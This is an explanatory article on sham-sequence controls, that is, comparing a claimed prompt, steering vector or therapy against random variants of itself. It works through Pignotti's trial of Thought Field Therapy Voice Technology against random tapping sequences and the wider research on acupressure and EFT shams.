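# Sham-sequence controls: testing a claimed prompting or steering technique against random variants of itself

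## What the control compares, and why doing nothing is the wrong comparison

A sham-sequence control tests a procedure whose maker claims that its exact formulation matters, by checking whether it works better than random formulations of the same kind. The clearest precedent comes from a psychotherapy in which clients tap sequences of acupressure points. In *Thought field therapy voice technology vs. random meridian point sequences*, Pignotti (2005) compared sequences chosen by a secret and expensive method with random ones. The design also suits artificial intelligence, where people sell and publish prompts and other ways of adjusting a model, claiming that the precise wording or numbers matter.

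Suppose a company sells a secret prompt that it says raises a language model's score on some test. A customer runs the test with and without the prompt, and the score does go up. The company's claim is true, but the customer still doesn't know whether the prompt was worth buying, because other text of about the same length and style, which anyone could have written in a minute, might have raised the score just as much. To find out, the customer has to compare the prompt with text of that kind rather than with no added text.

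### Terms from medicine and from AI

Medical researchers faced this problem long ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. A placebo, such as a sugar pill, looks like the real treatment but lacks the supposedly active ingredient. A sham is the equivalent for a procedure. In sham surgery, the surgeon makes the cut and closes it but leaves out the step that is supposed to heal. Blinding means keeping patients, the staff who treat them, or the assessors who score the results from knowing who gets which treatment.

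Linde, Niemann and colleagues (2010), in *How large are the nonspecific effects of acupuncture?*, call an effect specific if it comes solely from the component that makes the treatment work, according to the theory behind it. Effects of the treatment's incidental features are nonspecific. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* explains that the philosopher Adolph Grünbaum considered a treatment's features characteristic or incidental only relative to a theory of how the treatment works. Under the usual theory of how the antibiotic amoxicillin works, the drug's formula is characteristic, while the pill's colour, bulking agent and price are incidental. The seller of a secret prompt claims that its particular wording makes it work. Under that theory, the wording is characteristic, and the length of the text, or the mere fact that there is some text, is incidental.

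A prompt is the text a user or developer gives a language model, and a system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and output) to change its behaviour. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and many prompts are sold with the promise of doing this.

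The claimed technique is the exact prompt, vector or procedure whose maker says its formulation matters. A random variant, or sham, is a formulation of the same kind drawn at random. The variant pool is the set the experimenter draws from, together with the rule for drawing. The nonspecific effect is the part of the gain that random variants also produce, and the specific effect is whatever the claimed technique adds to that.

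### Splitting the gain

The two effects add up to the whole gain over doing nothing:

claimed − nothing = (random variants − nothing) + (claimed − random variants)

Each term is a score, and the score for random variants is an average over many draws. Say a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly with no prompt, 68% on average with random variants and 69% with the claimed prompt. The seller can accurately advertise a gain of 9 points, but 8 of those points are nonspecific and only 1 is specific. Even that 1 point may be luck, because individual variants will scatter around 68%. If many of them reach 69% or more, the claimed prompt performs like an ordinary random variant. A rank test makes this precise by counting the variants that score at least as high as the claimed prompt.

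The no-prompt score is still necessary. Without it nobody can say how large the nonspecific effect is, and medicine has a cautionary case. Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual effects*, criticise twelve meta-analyses that tried to measure placebo effects without an untreated group. Recent reviews of this sort had credited placebo effects with 50 to 75% of the total effect of pain treatments. A Cochrane review that compared placebo with no treatment found an effect on pain worth roughly 5 points on a scale of 100. Patients on a placebo also get better for reasons that have nothing to do with the placebo, and only an untreated group shows by how much. (Saueressig and colleagues call placebo effects "contextual" and keep "non-specific" for those other changes, so their terms don't line up with Linde's.)

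The equation is always true arithmetically, because the random-variant score is added once and subtracted once. Treating its two parts as separate causes also requires assuming that the nonspecific effect is as large under the claimed technique as under the random variants, and that the specific effect adds to it. *Are we drawing the right conclusions from randomised placebo-controlled trials?* describes a challenge to this assumption from Kirsch and colleagues, who argue that drug and placebo effects need not be additive. Saueressig and colleagues would keep the additive model unless there is real evidence against it and the resulting error would undermine the analysis.

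Additivity can fail on test scores because they have a ceiling. If random variants already bring a model to 97%, the best wording can add only 3 points, and a tiny specific effect on that test is weak evidence of how much the wording would help on a harder one. Linde and colleagues found a similar pattern in acupuncture trials, where a larger effect of sham over no treatment tended to go with a smaller effect of real acupuncture over sham. Some of that is probably an artefact, though, because a sham group that does well by chance raises the first difference and lowers the second.

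Their review also illustrates the split, using 37 trials that each had a real, a sham and an untreated group, with 5,754 patients in all. Sham acupuncture beat no acupuncture by 0.45 standard deviations, real acupuncture beat sham by 0.37, and real beat nothing by 0.77. (The parts do not sum exactly because the review pooled each comparison separately.) The real-versus-sham difference is the less certain of the two parts, at 0.59 in the smaller trials and only 0.15 in the larger ones. A later pooling of data from nearly 18,000 patients with chronic pain, which *Characteristics of Acupuncture Treatment Associated with Outcome* summarises, put that difference between 0.15 and 0.23, compared with 0.5 for real acupuncture against no acupuncture. Comparing real acupuncture only with no treatment would therefore overestimate the effect of needle placement by a factor of two or three.

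Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, found the same problem with a prompt. They trained a very small language model on French text and tested it on English questions. Putting a block of French–English word pairs before each question seemed to add 5 to 9 points on three tasks, as if the model were using the translations. They then tried the same number of random word pairs, unrelated to the question. With the answer format held constant, the model averaged 43.8% with no block, 46.1% with the relevant pairs and 46.4% with the random ones, so none of the gain depended on the pairs being relevant. Even pairing English words with themselves raised the score to 45.4%.

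This is weak evidence about prompts in general, because the check was an afterthought, the model is tiny, and the relevant and random pairs scored differently on only one of the three tasks, by 0.8 points. But the original interpretation is right only if the relevant pairs do better than the random ones, and they did not.

### Almost any text can move a model

Nonspecific effects can be large, at least in small models. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted runs of meaningless filler, such as spaces, full stops and dashes, into questions for models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by as much as 12.4 points. Jang and colleagues suggest that the extra positions give the model more room for computation before it has to answer. The 12.4-point gain was the best result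 from many combinations of filler character and quantity, so a random choice would do less. Larger models also gained less, and past about a thousand filler tokens accuracy nearly always fell to the level of guessing. Even so, for the smallest model, adding full stops could have shown a large, real improvement over adding nothing. Prompts made of real sentences can be just as irrelevant and still help. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts unrelated to the task and found some that matched or beat standard ones.

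Researchers with nothing to sell make the same mistake. They often test a model for bias by changing one detail of a question, such as the patient's gender, and counting how often the answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this with 919 medical exam questions and found that swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence of each question, which they liken to a placebo, 14.1% of the answers changed. The model looks sensitive to gender if the swapped questions are compared only with the originals, but the similar rate for paraphrases suggests that it is reacting to the change in wording.

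Running the untouched prompt many times doesn't fix the do-nothing comparison, because it measures the randomness in a model's answers to one text, not its sensitivity to a change of text. Yang and colleagues also tried this on a set of medical triage questions. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling could explain, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than a paraphrase produced.

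The stricter comparison can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether the person in a short biography was a professor or a nurse, swapping the person's gender shifted the odds in the expected direction by more than a paraphrase did, though the shift was small and rarely changed the final answer.

### Three claims that sellers run together

A seller who says that a technique "works" may mean that it helps, that it helps more than the ordinary alternatives, or that its exact wording is what helps. Each claim needs a different comparison. Comparing the technique with doing nothing is enough to show whether it helps, and in the example above it does, by 9 points. To learn whether it beats the alternatives, the customer has to try some, such as a plain instruction to work through each question step by step. If that instruction scores 72%, the customer should use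 it instead of the secret prompt.

A sham-sequence control tests only the claim about formulation. A technique with no specific effect can still be useful, and can even be the most useful option available. *Circular instead of hierarchical* describes this possibility in medicine as the efficacy paradox: one treatment helps 70% of patients overall and another helps 55%, yet only the second has a sizeable specific effect. Linde and colleagues describe a similar case, a large German trial in which both real and sham acupuncture did better for chronic low-back pain than treatment according to the national guidelines. German patients could get routine reimbursement only for the real acupuncture.

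The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model scores 60% with no prompt and 59% with the claimed prompt, but random variants distract it and lower its score to 52%. The exact wording then makes a 7-point difference, but the customer would still do better with no prompt.

When someone sells a secret technique, the claim about formulation is usually what justifies the price. Anyone can add text to a prompt for free, so the seller's secret is which text to add. If randomly drawn text does as well, that secret is worth nothing, even if the prompt works better than one with no added text.

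### How far the placebo analogy goes

A patient who takes a sugar pill may hope to get better, and that hope may change how the patient feels, or at least what the patient reports. We don't need to assume that anything similar happens in a language model. If a prompt includes a promise that the model will perform brilliantly and the score rises, the text has changed the output, and random variants that contain the same promise will show the same effect.

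Expectations can still affect the people who judge a model's output. Simon, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying placebo and trial participation effects on cognitive outcome measures*, followed 21 ageing dogs that received dummy capsules in a supplement trial. The owners had a view on what the capsules were for, though the dogs presumably did not. On one questionnaire, the owners' ratings of their dogs' impairment fell from 35 to 25 within a month and stayed there for half a year. The same dogs showed no significant change in laboratory tasks, which their owners did not see. With so few dogs, a modest real improvement could have been missed (scores on one task did drift upwards), and on a second questionnaire the improvement had gone by the third month. Even so, a similar gap seems likely between how a person who has paid for a prompt rates its results and how those results score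 against an answer key.

A scorer's expectations matter more when the scoring takes more judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by about 0.23 standard deviations on subjective outcomes, but that the bias was negligible in an analysis that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reached a similar conclusion, with low to moderate certainty. A program that checks multiple-choice answers therefore needs no blinding, but a person who grades essays should not know which prompt produced them.

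Operators can bias a comparison even if they don't score the outputs. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that staff who know the assignments may give the groups different treatment or attention. Similarly, an operator testing a model might rerun the claimed prompt after a formatting error but let the same error stand for the variants. Accidental differences between runs can also bias the comparison. Part of the 5-to-9-point difference that Wasserman and Beauchemin first saw arose because the runs with word pairs used a French answer template and the runs without them used an English one.

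In some respects a model is easier to test than a patient. Untreated patients may resent being left out, drop out of the trial or look for treatment elsewhere, which makes the comparison with doing nothing harder to interpret. They may also recover by themselves. A model with fixed weights does none of these things, and the experimenter can ask it the same question under every condition, which is seldom possible with a person. However, if a model's answers vary from run to run, an experimenter who retests only the questions it got wrong will probably see some improvement whatever the new prompt is, much as patients who enrol at their worst tend to feel better later.

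The analogy is weakest on whether the control is inert. A placebo should do nothing by itself, and Linde and colleagues note that researchers often speak of "sham" acupuncture partly because nobody can be sure that fake needling is inert. If it has a physical effect of its own, the trial compares two active treatments and may understate what acupuncture does. A random prompt is not inert either, as the full stops and dashes show. This doesn't undermine a test of the claim that only one wording works, because that claim implies that a random wording should do worse, even if it has some effect.

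## The 2005 trial of a secret tapping method against random sequences

Roger Callahan, an American psychologist, also claimed that the exact formulation matters, in his case the sequence of taps on the body. In Thought Field Therapy (TFT), a client thinks about something distressing while tapping a series of acupressure points. Callahan believed that the right points and their order depend on the problem, and he charged $100,000 to teach a secret method of finding them. Monica Pignotti, a therapist who had learned the method, compared it with picking sequences at random.

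### Thought Field Therapy and Voice Technology

Callahan says he discovered the treatment by accident. *Can We Really Tap Our Problems Away?* (Gaudiano and Herbert, 2000) relates that he was taking an acupuncture class while treating a woman named Mary for a severe fear of water. He told her to tap firmly under her eye, and he reported that the fear vanished at once. Callahan came to believe that psychological problems are blockages in a "thought field", an invisible energy field in the body. Tapping supposedly adds energy along the meridians, the channels for life force in traditional Chinese medicine, and clears the blockage. The client also rolls the eyes, counts and hums a few bars of a song. Gaudiano and Herbert point out that there is no scientific evidence for thought fields.

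There are a great many sequences to choose from. TFT recognises 14 meridians, which Devilly (2005), in *Power Therapies and possible threats to the science of psychology and psychiatry*, says allow about 87 billion tapping routines. (That is the number of orders in which someone could tap 14 points once each.)

Callahan taught three ways of choosing a tapping sequence. At the lowest level, the therapist uses a fixed sequence, or "algorithm", for each type of problem. At the next, the therapist tests the client's muscles to work out an individual sequence. According to GoodTherapy's *thought field therapy*, a muscle is supposed to test strong when the therapist has found a correct point. At the highest level, called Voice Technology, the practitioner listens to the client over the telephone and "diagnoses" the sequence from the voice. According to Gaudiano and Herbert, a TFT website promised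 therapists success rates of 80% with the fixed sequences, 90 to 95% with individual diagnosis and over 97% with Voice Technology.

These figures imply that the choice of sequence matters, since the success rate is supposed to rise as the choice gets more precise. Callahan also claimed this outright, and *Heart Rate Variability Does Not Tap Putative Efficacy of Thought Field Therapy* (Kline, 2001) quotes him as writing that individual diagnosis gives better results than the fixed sequences. His evidence was that thousands of clients had made little progress until they received a more specific procedure. But that would happen even if the sequence made no difference, because a therapist who keeps trying new sequences until the client feels better will always find that the last one seemed to work.

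The *thought field therapy* entry in The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes an advertisement for the $100,000 course, which consisted of three days alone with Callahan and three years of follow-up support. Trainees had to sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Pignotti, Callahan charged his own clients $600 an hour. In a later blog post, quoted in *TFT mangler fortsatt vitenskapelig dokumentasjon*, Pignotti wrote that the price of the course had reached $120,000 and that a new lower-level version cost $5,000.

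Gaudiano and Herbert report that the Arizona licensing board put a psychologist on probation for refusing to give details of Voice Technology to support a claim about its success. Callahan says instead that the board objected to misleading statements in a newspaper article and did not rule against TFT itself.

Gary Craig, an engineer who had also taken the training, thought there was little to hide. He told Devilly that he had spent $110,000 learning TFT, and said that anyone could learn the secret behind Voice Technology at a weekend workshop for a few hundred dollars. He also said he had seen therapists tap in the wrong order, or use the wrong sequence for the problem, and still get results. Craig founded a rival therapy, Emotional Freedom Techniques, which uses a single routine for every problem, and told Devilly that the routine works just as well in reverse. As Gaudiano and Herbert note,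 his anecdotes contradict Callahan's, and more anecdotes on either side could not have settled the matter.

### The evidence before the trial

The 97% figure matches the results of two studies of callers to radio programmes, which Leonoff (2017) compares in *Phobia and Anxiety Treatment by Telephone and Radio*. (2017 is the date of a repost.) Callahan in 1987 and Leonoff in 1996 each used Voice Technology to treat 68 callers with phobias or anxiety live on the air, and each counted 66 successes.

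Callers rated their distress before and after treatment on the Subjective Units of Distress (SUD) scale, which ran up to 10. Treatment averaged between four and a half and six minutes, including conversation. The average rating fell from 8.35 to 2.01 in Callahan's study and from 8.19 to about 1.6 in Leonoff's. These are big reductions, but a fall of only two points counted as a success, even if the caller went from 8 to 6 and was still quite distressed. Neither study followed callers up or had a control group. Leonoff also miscalculates the average improvement in the second study as 75.2%, when the averages work out at about 81%.

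The callers had volunteered, and they gave their ratings on live radio to the person who had just treated them. Gaudiano and Herbert make a similar complaint about Callahan's television demonstrations, where people are under pressure to respond as they think others expect. According to Pignotti, the other support for the 97% figure came from practitioner trainings, which also had no control groups.

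Callahan had been refining the method for about six years, and Leonoff was in the first year of learning it. Leonoff concluded from their equal success rates that the procedure is powerful and predictable, whatever the practitioner's expertise. One would also expect equal rates if expertise in choosing sequences contributed nothing.

In a reply to critics, Callahan (2001), in *Thought Field Therapy*, proposed that a treatment with a success rate of 75% or more doesn't need a control group "in order to know something is taking place". He quoted neurologists who say that a completely effective treatment for multiple sclerosis would be obvious without a controlled trial. He also called it farcical to suggest that the passage of time explained his results when only minutes had passed.

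He has a point about time, since a long-standing phobia seldom goes away on its own in five minutes. But Callahan also claimed that diagnosing the right sequence mattered. A 97% success rate might be evidence that people feel better after a tapping session, but not that the diagnosis helped, because a random sequence might have worked as well. Nobody seems to have checked. When Gaudiano and Herbert asked Craig in January 2000 about testing a placebo sequence, he said that he had never done it and knew of nobody who had.

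### How Pignotti tested it

Pignotti tried to copy the earlier studies as closely as possible and add the missing control group. She randomly assigned 66 people from practitioner trainings to two groups of 33. One group received Voice Technology, with a sequence diagnosed individually for each person, and the other received a randomly selected sequence of acupressure points. Everyone rated their distress on the SUD scale before and after treatment.

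Pignotti analysed the distress ratings with a two-way analysis of variance, which examined the effects of two factors: the treatment group and whether the rating came before or after treatment. If Voice Technology has a specific effect, distress should fall further in the Voice Technology group than in the random-sequence group. She also classified each treatment as successful or unsuccessful and used a chi-square test to check whether the proportion of successes differed between the groups by more than chance would readily produce.

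Distress fell significantly in both groups, and an analysis of variance showed no significant difference between them. Pignotti concluded that Voice Technology works no better than random tapping of acupressure points.

Pignotti's conclusion is a little stronger than her result allows. The difference may have failed to reach significance because there was none or because the trial, with only 66 people, was too small to detect it. The averages and success rates would help distinguish these possibilities, but her abstract, from a social work conference in January 2005, includes neither, and it gives no separate result for the chi-square test. The Skeptic's Dictionary reports, at second hand, that she got the same good results with both groups.

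The trial was single-blind, which normally means that the subjects did not know which treatment they were getting but the person treating them did. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, Pignotti treated both groups herself. If so, she could have affected the results unintentionally, for example by sounding more confident with one group or asking for the final rating in a different tone. A stricter trial could have had one practitioner diagnose everyone by voice and a second person read out either the diagnosed sequence or a random one, without knowing which it was.

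### What the comparison isolates

Voice Technology is a method of choosing tapping sequences, so the trial tested whether sequences chosen this way do better than random ones, not whether any particular sequence works. The only intended difference between the groups was which points people tapped and in what order.

This matters because other parts of a TFT session might help. Clients repeatedly think about what frightens them, which Gaudiano and Herbert identify as imagery exposure, an established technique in behaviour therapy. They also recite coping statements and have the attention of an enthusiastic therapist. If both groups received these elements equally, the elements cannot explain a difference between the groups, though they may explain why both improved.

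Few people in the random group are likely to have got the right sequence by luck. There are 2,184 ways to pick just three of the 14 points in order without repeats, and far more ways to pick a longer sequence. A random sequence could still include some of the right points, but if those were enough to bring relief, the exact sequence would matter much less than Callahan claimed.

The trial can't show whether tapping acupressure points does any good, because both groups tapped them. The result counts against Callahan's theory but is consistent with Craig's, in which the order doesn't matter. It is also consistent with the view that meridians don't exist and people feel better for other reasons. Distinguishing between these last two explanations requires a group that taps somewhere else on the body. Pignotti's control group tapped real acupressure points in a random sequence, but The Skeptic's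 Dictionary describes it as tapping at random places and takes the result as a sign of a placebo effect.

She also had no untreated group, so the trial could measure only the specific effect, not how much of the improvement in either group came from the treatment.

### The weaknesses that Pignotti listed

Pignotti warned against taking the improvement in both groups as support for acupressure therapies. She listed several flaws:

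- no sham points to control for placebo effects
- no control for subjects' expectations or for pressure to report improvement
- a vast array of different symptoms
- no valid assessment measures
- no follow-up

Most of these weaknesses came from copying the earlier studies. They make the fall in distress very hard to interpret, but they do less harm to the comparison between the groups. For instance, people at a TFT training probably expect tapping to work, but as long as they don't know which sequence they have, that expectation should lower both groups' distress ratings about equally.

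Some of the flaws could have hidden a real difference, though. The trial mixed many kinds of problem and measured them with a single self-rating, which adds random variation and makes a small effect harder to see. High expectations could also have lowered nearly everyone's distress so much that the right sequence had little left to improve. And because the trial had no follow-up, it would have missed any longer-lasting benefit from the right sequence.

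Callahan could not easily have used these flaws to dismiss the result, because the studies behind his own 97% figure had the same flaws. Anyone who accepts self-ratings taken within minutes as evidence that Voice Technology works should also accept them when they are used to compare it with random tapping.

Callahan did reject one of the criticisms on the list. In his 2001 reply, he said that paying clients have no need to please their therapist, and that TFT also works on infants, horses, dogs and cats, which presumably aren't trying to please the therapist either. But radio callers and people at a training are not typical paying clients. A person also has to judge whether an animal is better, and the dog owners in the supplement trial by Simon and colleagues saw an improvement after dummy capsules.

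### The tester's change of mind

Because Callahan kept Voice Technology secret, only someone he had trained could run this trial. Pignotti had been one of his most trusted associates. Robb (2005), in *The Skeptics of "Energy" Therapies*, reports that Pignotti came across TFT on an internet forum in 1996, was sceptical, tried it on herself and felt her anxieties disappear. She later led dozens of trainings and treated hundreds of clients with Voice Technology. In his 2001 reply, Callahan thanked her for her "especially helpful" suggestions.

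She told Robb that she was stunned when she learned what the secret method was, but that by then she had publicly committed herself to TFT and wanted to believe in it. Her doubts grew when she and other Voice Technology practitioners tested the same client at the same time and disagreed about whether a substance was toxic to the client. (TFT practitioners blame such "toxins" when a problem comes back.) These informal checks concerned toxins rather than tapping sequences, but they cast doubt on whether practitioners can reliably diagnose anything from a voice.

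By the time Pignotti presented the trial, she was calling TFT pseudoscientific. Researchers often find what they hope to find, which is a particular worry when they also deliver the treatments. A critic might have used Voice Technology half-heartedly, while a believer might have used it with more conviction than random tapping. The abstract does not date the treatment sessions, so it isn't clear whether she was a critic or a believer when she treated people.

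Callahan had trained the tester, she had long experience with Voice Technology, and Leonoff had reported that someone in the first year of study could match Callahan's success rate. These facts count against the objection that she did it badly. Still, the best way to answer doubts about one tester is for another to repeat the trial, preferably with a practitioner Callahan had chosen.

### What Callahan answered

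Callahan and Pignotti's argument in print was over heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. In 2001 the *Journal of Clinical Psychology* published a group of papers on TFT without peer review, alongside critiques. In one of the TFT papers, *Heart rate variability as an outcome measure for Thought Field Therapy*, Pignotti and Steinberg (2001) presented 39 cases in which a fall in distress usually came with an improvement in heart-rate variability, and they described the measure as free of placebo effects. Callahan also used it as objective evidence for TFT.

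Kline objected that Callahan had focused on clients whose readings were very high or very low. Extreme readings tend to be less extreme the next time, even without treatment. Kline added that slow breathing affects the measure, so a client's reading might improve just because they relaxed while tapping. Callahan replied that low readings are very stable, which is why they can predict death, and that expecting them to rise by themselves is like expecting an empty petrol tank to refill itself. If the readings are as stable as he says, they would drift back less than Kline suggests. Measuring untreated people twice would have shown how much readings drift, but Callahan had only case reports.

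In *Regarding the October 2001 Journal of Clinical Psychology special issue* (2005), Pignotti retracted the conclusions of her earlier paper and said that TFT's proponents had to demonstrate that it works. Callahan responded in *Unprecedented improvements in short‐term heart rate variability due to Thought Field Therapy* (2005) that she had no evidence for her criticisms of the measure. He also cited changes in skin colour and a rise in T-cells, a type of immune cell, after successful treatment. Pignotti's rejoinder, *Callahan fails to meet the burden of proof for Thought Field Therapy claims* (2005), accused him of evading the main issues and offering more anecdotes.

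Neither of Callahan's replies answers the trial of random sequences. The 2001 reply came before Pignotti presented the trial, and the abstract of the 2005 reply deals only with heart-rate variability and other bodily measures. Heart-rate data, however good, could not have answered the trial without similar data from people who tapped random sequences.

In his 2001 reply, Callahan dismissed research that relies on tests of statistical significance, on the grounds that a difference that takes a refined test to reveal is too small to matter. By that standard, if Voice Technology has an advantage over random tapping that was too small to show up among the trial's 66 people, that advantage doesn't matter much either.

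## Choosing the variants: what the sham keeps and what it removes

Pignotti's random sequences of real acupressure points were a suitable control for Callahan's claim but would be a poor one for Craig's Emotional Freedom Techniques (EFT). The order of the points supposedly makes no difference in EFT, so a test of it needs a control group that taps somewhere other than those points. The claim that a sham-sequence control tests therefore depends on which features of the technique the random variants keep.

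### A ladder of tapping shams

There are at least six things to compare a tapping treatment with. From the most similar to the least, they are:

1. Tapping the same points in a random order. Only the order changes, so if the real treatment does better, the order matters.
2. Tapping other real acupressure points. If the real treatment does better, it matters which points the client taps for a given problem.
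3. Tapping places that are not acupressure points. The client still taps the body, says the same words and gets the same attention. A difference would show that acupressure points are better than other patches of skin.
4. Tapping a doll. The client makes the same movements but doesn't tap their own body. A difference would show that tapping the body matters.
5. Doing something else, such as slow breathing. At best, this keeps the length of the session, the therapist's attention and the client's hopes. A difference would show that the whole tapping routine beats that activity, but not why.
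6. Doing nothing. Only the passage of time and the repeated questionnaires stay the same. A difference would show that the treatment helps.

Pignotti drew both the points and their order at random, so her trial combined the first two.

Shams on lower rungs remove more features, so beating one shows less about any single feature. If tapping beats breathing, the reason could be the points, the rhythm or the novelty. But failing to beat a sham on a low rung is more damaging. If tapping the right points in the right order does no better than tapping a doll, then the order, the points and the contact with the body all seem to add nothing, unless one of them helps and another does harm.

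### What the tapping trials found

Waite and Holder (2003) randomly assigned 119 people to ordinary EFT, EFT with taps away from the meridians, tapping on a doll, or no tapping. All three tapping groups improved significantly (p = 0.003 for ordinary EFT and p < 0.001 for each of the other two), but the no-tapping group did not (p = 0.255). A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real effect. On the face of it, tapping helps regardless of what people tap.

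That reading needs some caution, because each of these p-values compares a group with its own starting point, and a group can miss significance while improving nearly as much as the others. With only about 30 people per group, the trial could also have missed a modest advantage for real points. A believer in meridians could also object that tapping a doll stimulates the fingertips, where acupuncture charts show points.

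The evidence in favour of real points comes mainly from three trials that Feinstein, a proponent of tapping, cites in *How tapping works* (2025). Feinstein considers sham points the closest researchers can come to isolating what acupressure points contribute. In a trial of teachers at risk of burnout, tapping real points reduced emotional exhaustion more than tapping sham points. The second trial found the same for stress in students. Feinstein describes its participants as veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the trial's title refers to students. Sears and Rogers, in *Immediate Effects of the Emotional Freedom Technique or "Tapping" on Stress Symptoms*, describe what appears to be the same trial, with 56 participants.

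*The effectiveness of emotional freedom techniques (EFT) on depression of postmenopausal women* (Mehdipour, Abedi and colleagues, 2021), the third trial, had the most striking results. It randomly assigned 88 women with mild to moderate depression to learn either EFT or a version with sham points. The EFT group had two training sessions and then practised once a day for eight weeks. Average scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell from 20.9 to 11.0 with real points, but from 19.2 to 17.0 with sham points. By the end, 63% of the EFT group and 34% of the sham group were free of depression.

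Feinstein (2023), in *Using energy psychology to remediate emotional wounds rooted in childhood trauma*, calls this the most stringent study of the question and describes the two treatments as otherwise identical. If they were, the study is good evidence that the points matter. But the women practised at home, so a fair comparison also required both groups to practise equally often and find their routines equally convincing. The sham group improved by only about two points in eight weeks, which is surprisingly little if the women believed in the routine, especially since Waite and Holder's sham tappers improved about as much as the people who received ordinary EFT. Real points may have a large effect on depression, or the sham routine may have been so unconvincing that some of the women gave up on it.

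Feinstein concedes that one or more of the three trials had a small sample, a brief treatment, weak randomisation, researchers who may have favoured EFT, or different instructions for the two groups. Different instructions are the most serious flaw for a sham comparison, because they would mean that the points were not the only thing that changed. His 2025 review also omits Waite and Holder's trial, which also used sham points.

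Proponents and critics have also disagreed over a meta-analysis of three earlier studies. *Is Tapping on Acupuncture Points an Active Ingredient in Emotional Freedom Techniques?* (Church and colleagues, 2018) found that people who tapped acupressure points did 0.47 standard deviations better than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.94), and concluded that acupressure was an active ingredient. *Tapping Away at a Misleading Meta-analysis* (Spielmans, Rosen and Spence-Sing, 2020) recalculated the advantage as 0.38 (−0.10 to 0.87) and concluded that there was no specific benefit.

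The two estimates are close. The critics' interval includes zero, but it also includes a large benefit, so it doesn't show that the points are useless. Their objections to the comparisons are more serious. According to Spielmans and colleagues, two of the three studies didn't isolate the effect of tapping acupressure points, the comparison groups didn't receive genuine therapies, and nobody controlled for the allegiances of the researchers and therapists. If so, even a reliable advantage of 0.47 would not have shown that the points were responsible. Church and colleagues later published a correction, which the critics also rejected. The trial of 88 women came out after the original exchange, so neither estimate includes it.

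Allegiance matters in this field partly because some researchers also sell training. Pfund, Boness and Tolin (2024), in a commentary on the favourable meta-analysis *Emotional freedom techniques for treating post traumatic stress disorder*, object that its first author had not disclosed leading paid EFT trainings.

Most evidence for tapping comes from studies with less closely matched controls. Wells, Polglase and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of a meridian-based intervention, Emotional Freedom Techniques (EFT)*, gave people with phobias of small animals 30 minutes of either EFT (18 people) or deep breathing (17 people). EFT did better on a behavioural test and three self-report measures, but not on pulse rate. However, the breathing group did not get the part of EFT that encourages clients to see their problem differently, so the tapping points may have contributed nothing to the improvement.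 Feinstein acknowledges that such comparisons change more than the tapping.

In Church, Yount and Brooks's *The effect of emotional freedom techniques on stress biochemistry* (2012), 83 people had an hour of EFT, a supportive interview or no treatment. Feinstein reports that cortisol, a stress hormone, fell by 24.4% after EFT and 14.2% after the interview. As with Callahan's heart-rate data, an objective measure doesn't make up for the lack of a sham group. *Emotional Freedom Techniques for Anxiety Disorders*, a 2025 review of seven randomised trials, lists no intervention, supportive interviews, cognitive behavioural therapy, breathing and muscle relaxation as controls, but not sham points.

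Feinstein reports that more than 99% of some 300 tapping studies found a significant improvement on at least one measure, though he allows that publication bias may have inflated the figure. This is very little evidence about the points. He also cites a study of 1,722 people who improved after a single tapping session with hardly any talking, and takes this as support for the view that stimulating the points is essential. But all of them tapped, so the study can't show that the points, or even the tapping, were necessary.

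None of this supports Callahan's claim about sequences. Even if tapping real points works better than tapping sham points, the order might not matter, and Feinstein himself lists the choice of points, their sequence and the intensity of tapping as matters for future research.

### A sham can be too strong or too weak

Acupressure trials, in which someone presses points rather than tapping them, have used a wider range of shams. *Sham Acupressure Controls Used in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Tan, Suen and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 66 trials with 7,265 participants. In 40 of them, the sham group received acupressure at places that are not acupressure points, and in five, at real points thought irrelevant to the patient's problem. The other 21 kept the right point but removed the pressure, either by touching the point lightly or by using a dummy device, such as a wristband without its plastic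 button.

Real acupressure did significantly better than sham in 41 of the 64 trials that reported a comparison. This count is generous, because a trial with several main outcomes needed a significant difference on only one. The results varied with the sham:

- irrelevant real points: 5 of 5 trials favoured real acupressure
- light touch on the right point: 7 of 7
- places that are not acupressure points: 24 of 38
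- dummy devices on the right point: 5 of 14

Light touch and dummy devices both remove the pressure, but real acupressure outperformed light touch in every trial and dummy devices in only about a third. This is possibly because patients can easily tell when someone is barely touching them, particularly if they have had acupressure before, while a dummy wristband looks like a real one. But the trials also treated different problems. Most of the light-touch trials involved women about to give birth, and all 14 dummy-device trials concerned nausea or vomiting. Tan and colleagues found no clear association between the type of sham and the result, and considered the trials too different to pool.

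A sham that keeps the active ingredient can hide a real effect, because both groups get the benefit. Tan and colleagues warn that acupuncturists recognise more than 2,000 extra points off the meridians, so a supposedly inactive spot may be one of them. They also suggest that light touch can itself relieve pain by stimulating nerves in the skin. In one small trial, paramedics pressed either the recommended points or irrelevant ones on patients with a broken forearm. One of the irrelevant points is a standard treatment for shoulder and back pain, and Tan and colleagues thought it might have relieved the patients' pain too. The recommended points still did better. Because an active sham reduces the measured difference between groups, it could explain why a trial found no benefit, but not why the real treatment did better.

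Defenders can take the excuse too far. Tan and colleagues mention the principle in acupuncture theory that stimulating any point affects the whole body. If this effect is large enough to invalidate every sham, no comparison of points could count against the theory. But then it hardly matters which points a therapist chooses, so there is no reason to pay for a diagnosis to choose them.

The opposite error is a sham that is visibly weaker, shorter or less credible than the real treatment. The real treatment can then outperform the sham even if the component being tested does nothing. Of the 50 acupressure trials that reported how hard the practitioners pressed, 26 gave the sham group light pressure or none. That is appropriate if the claim is about pressure, but not if it is about the choice of points.

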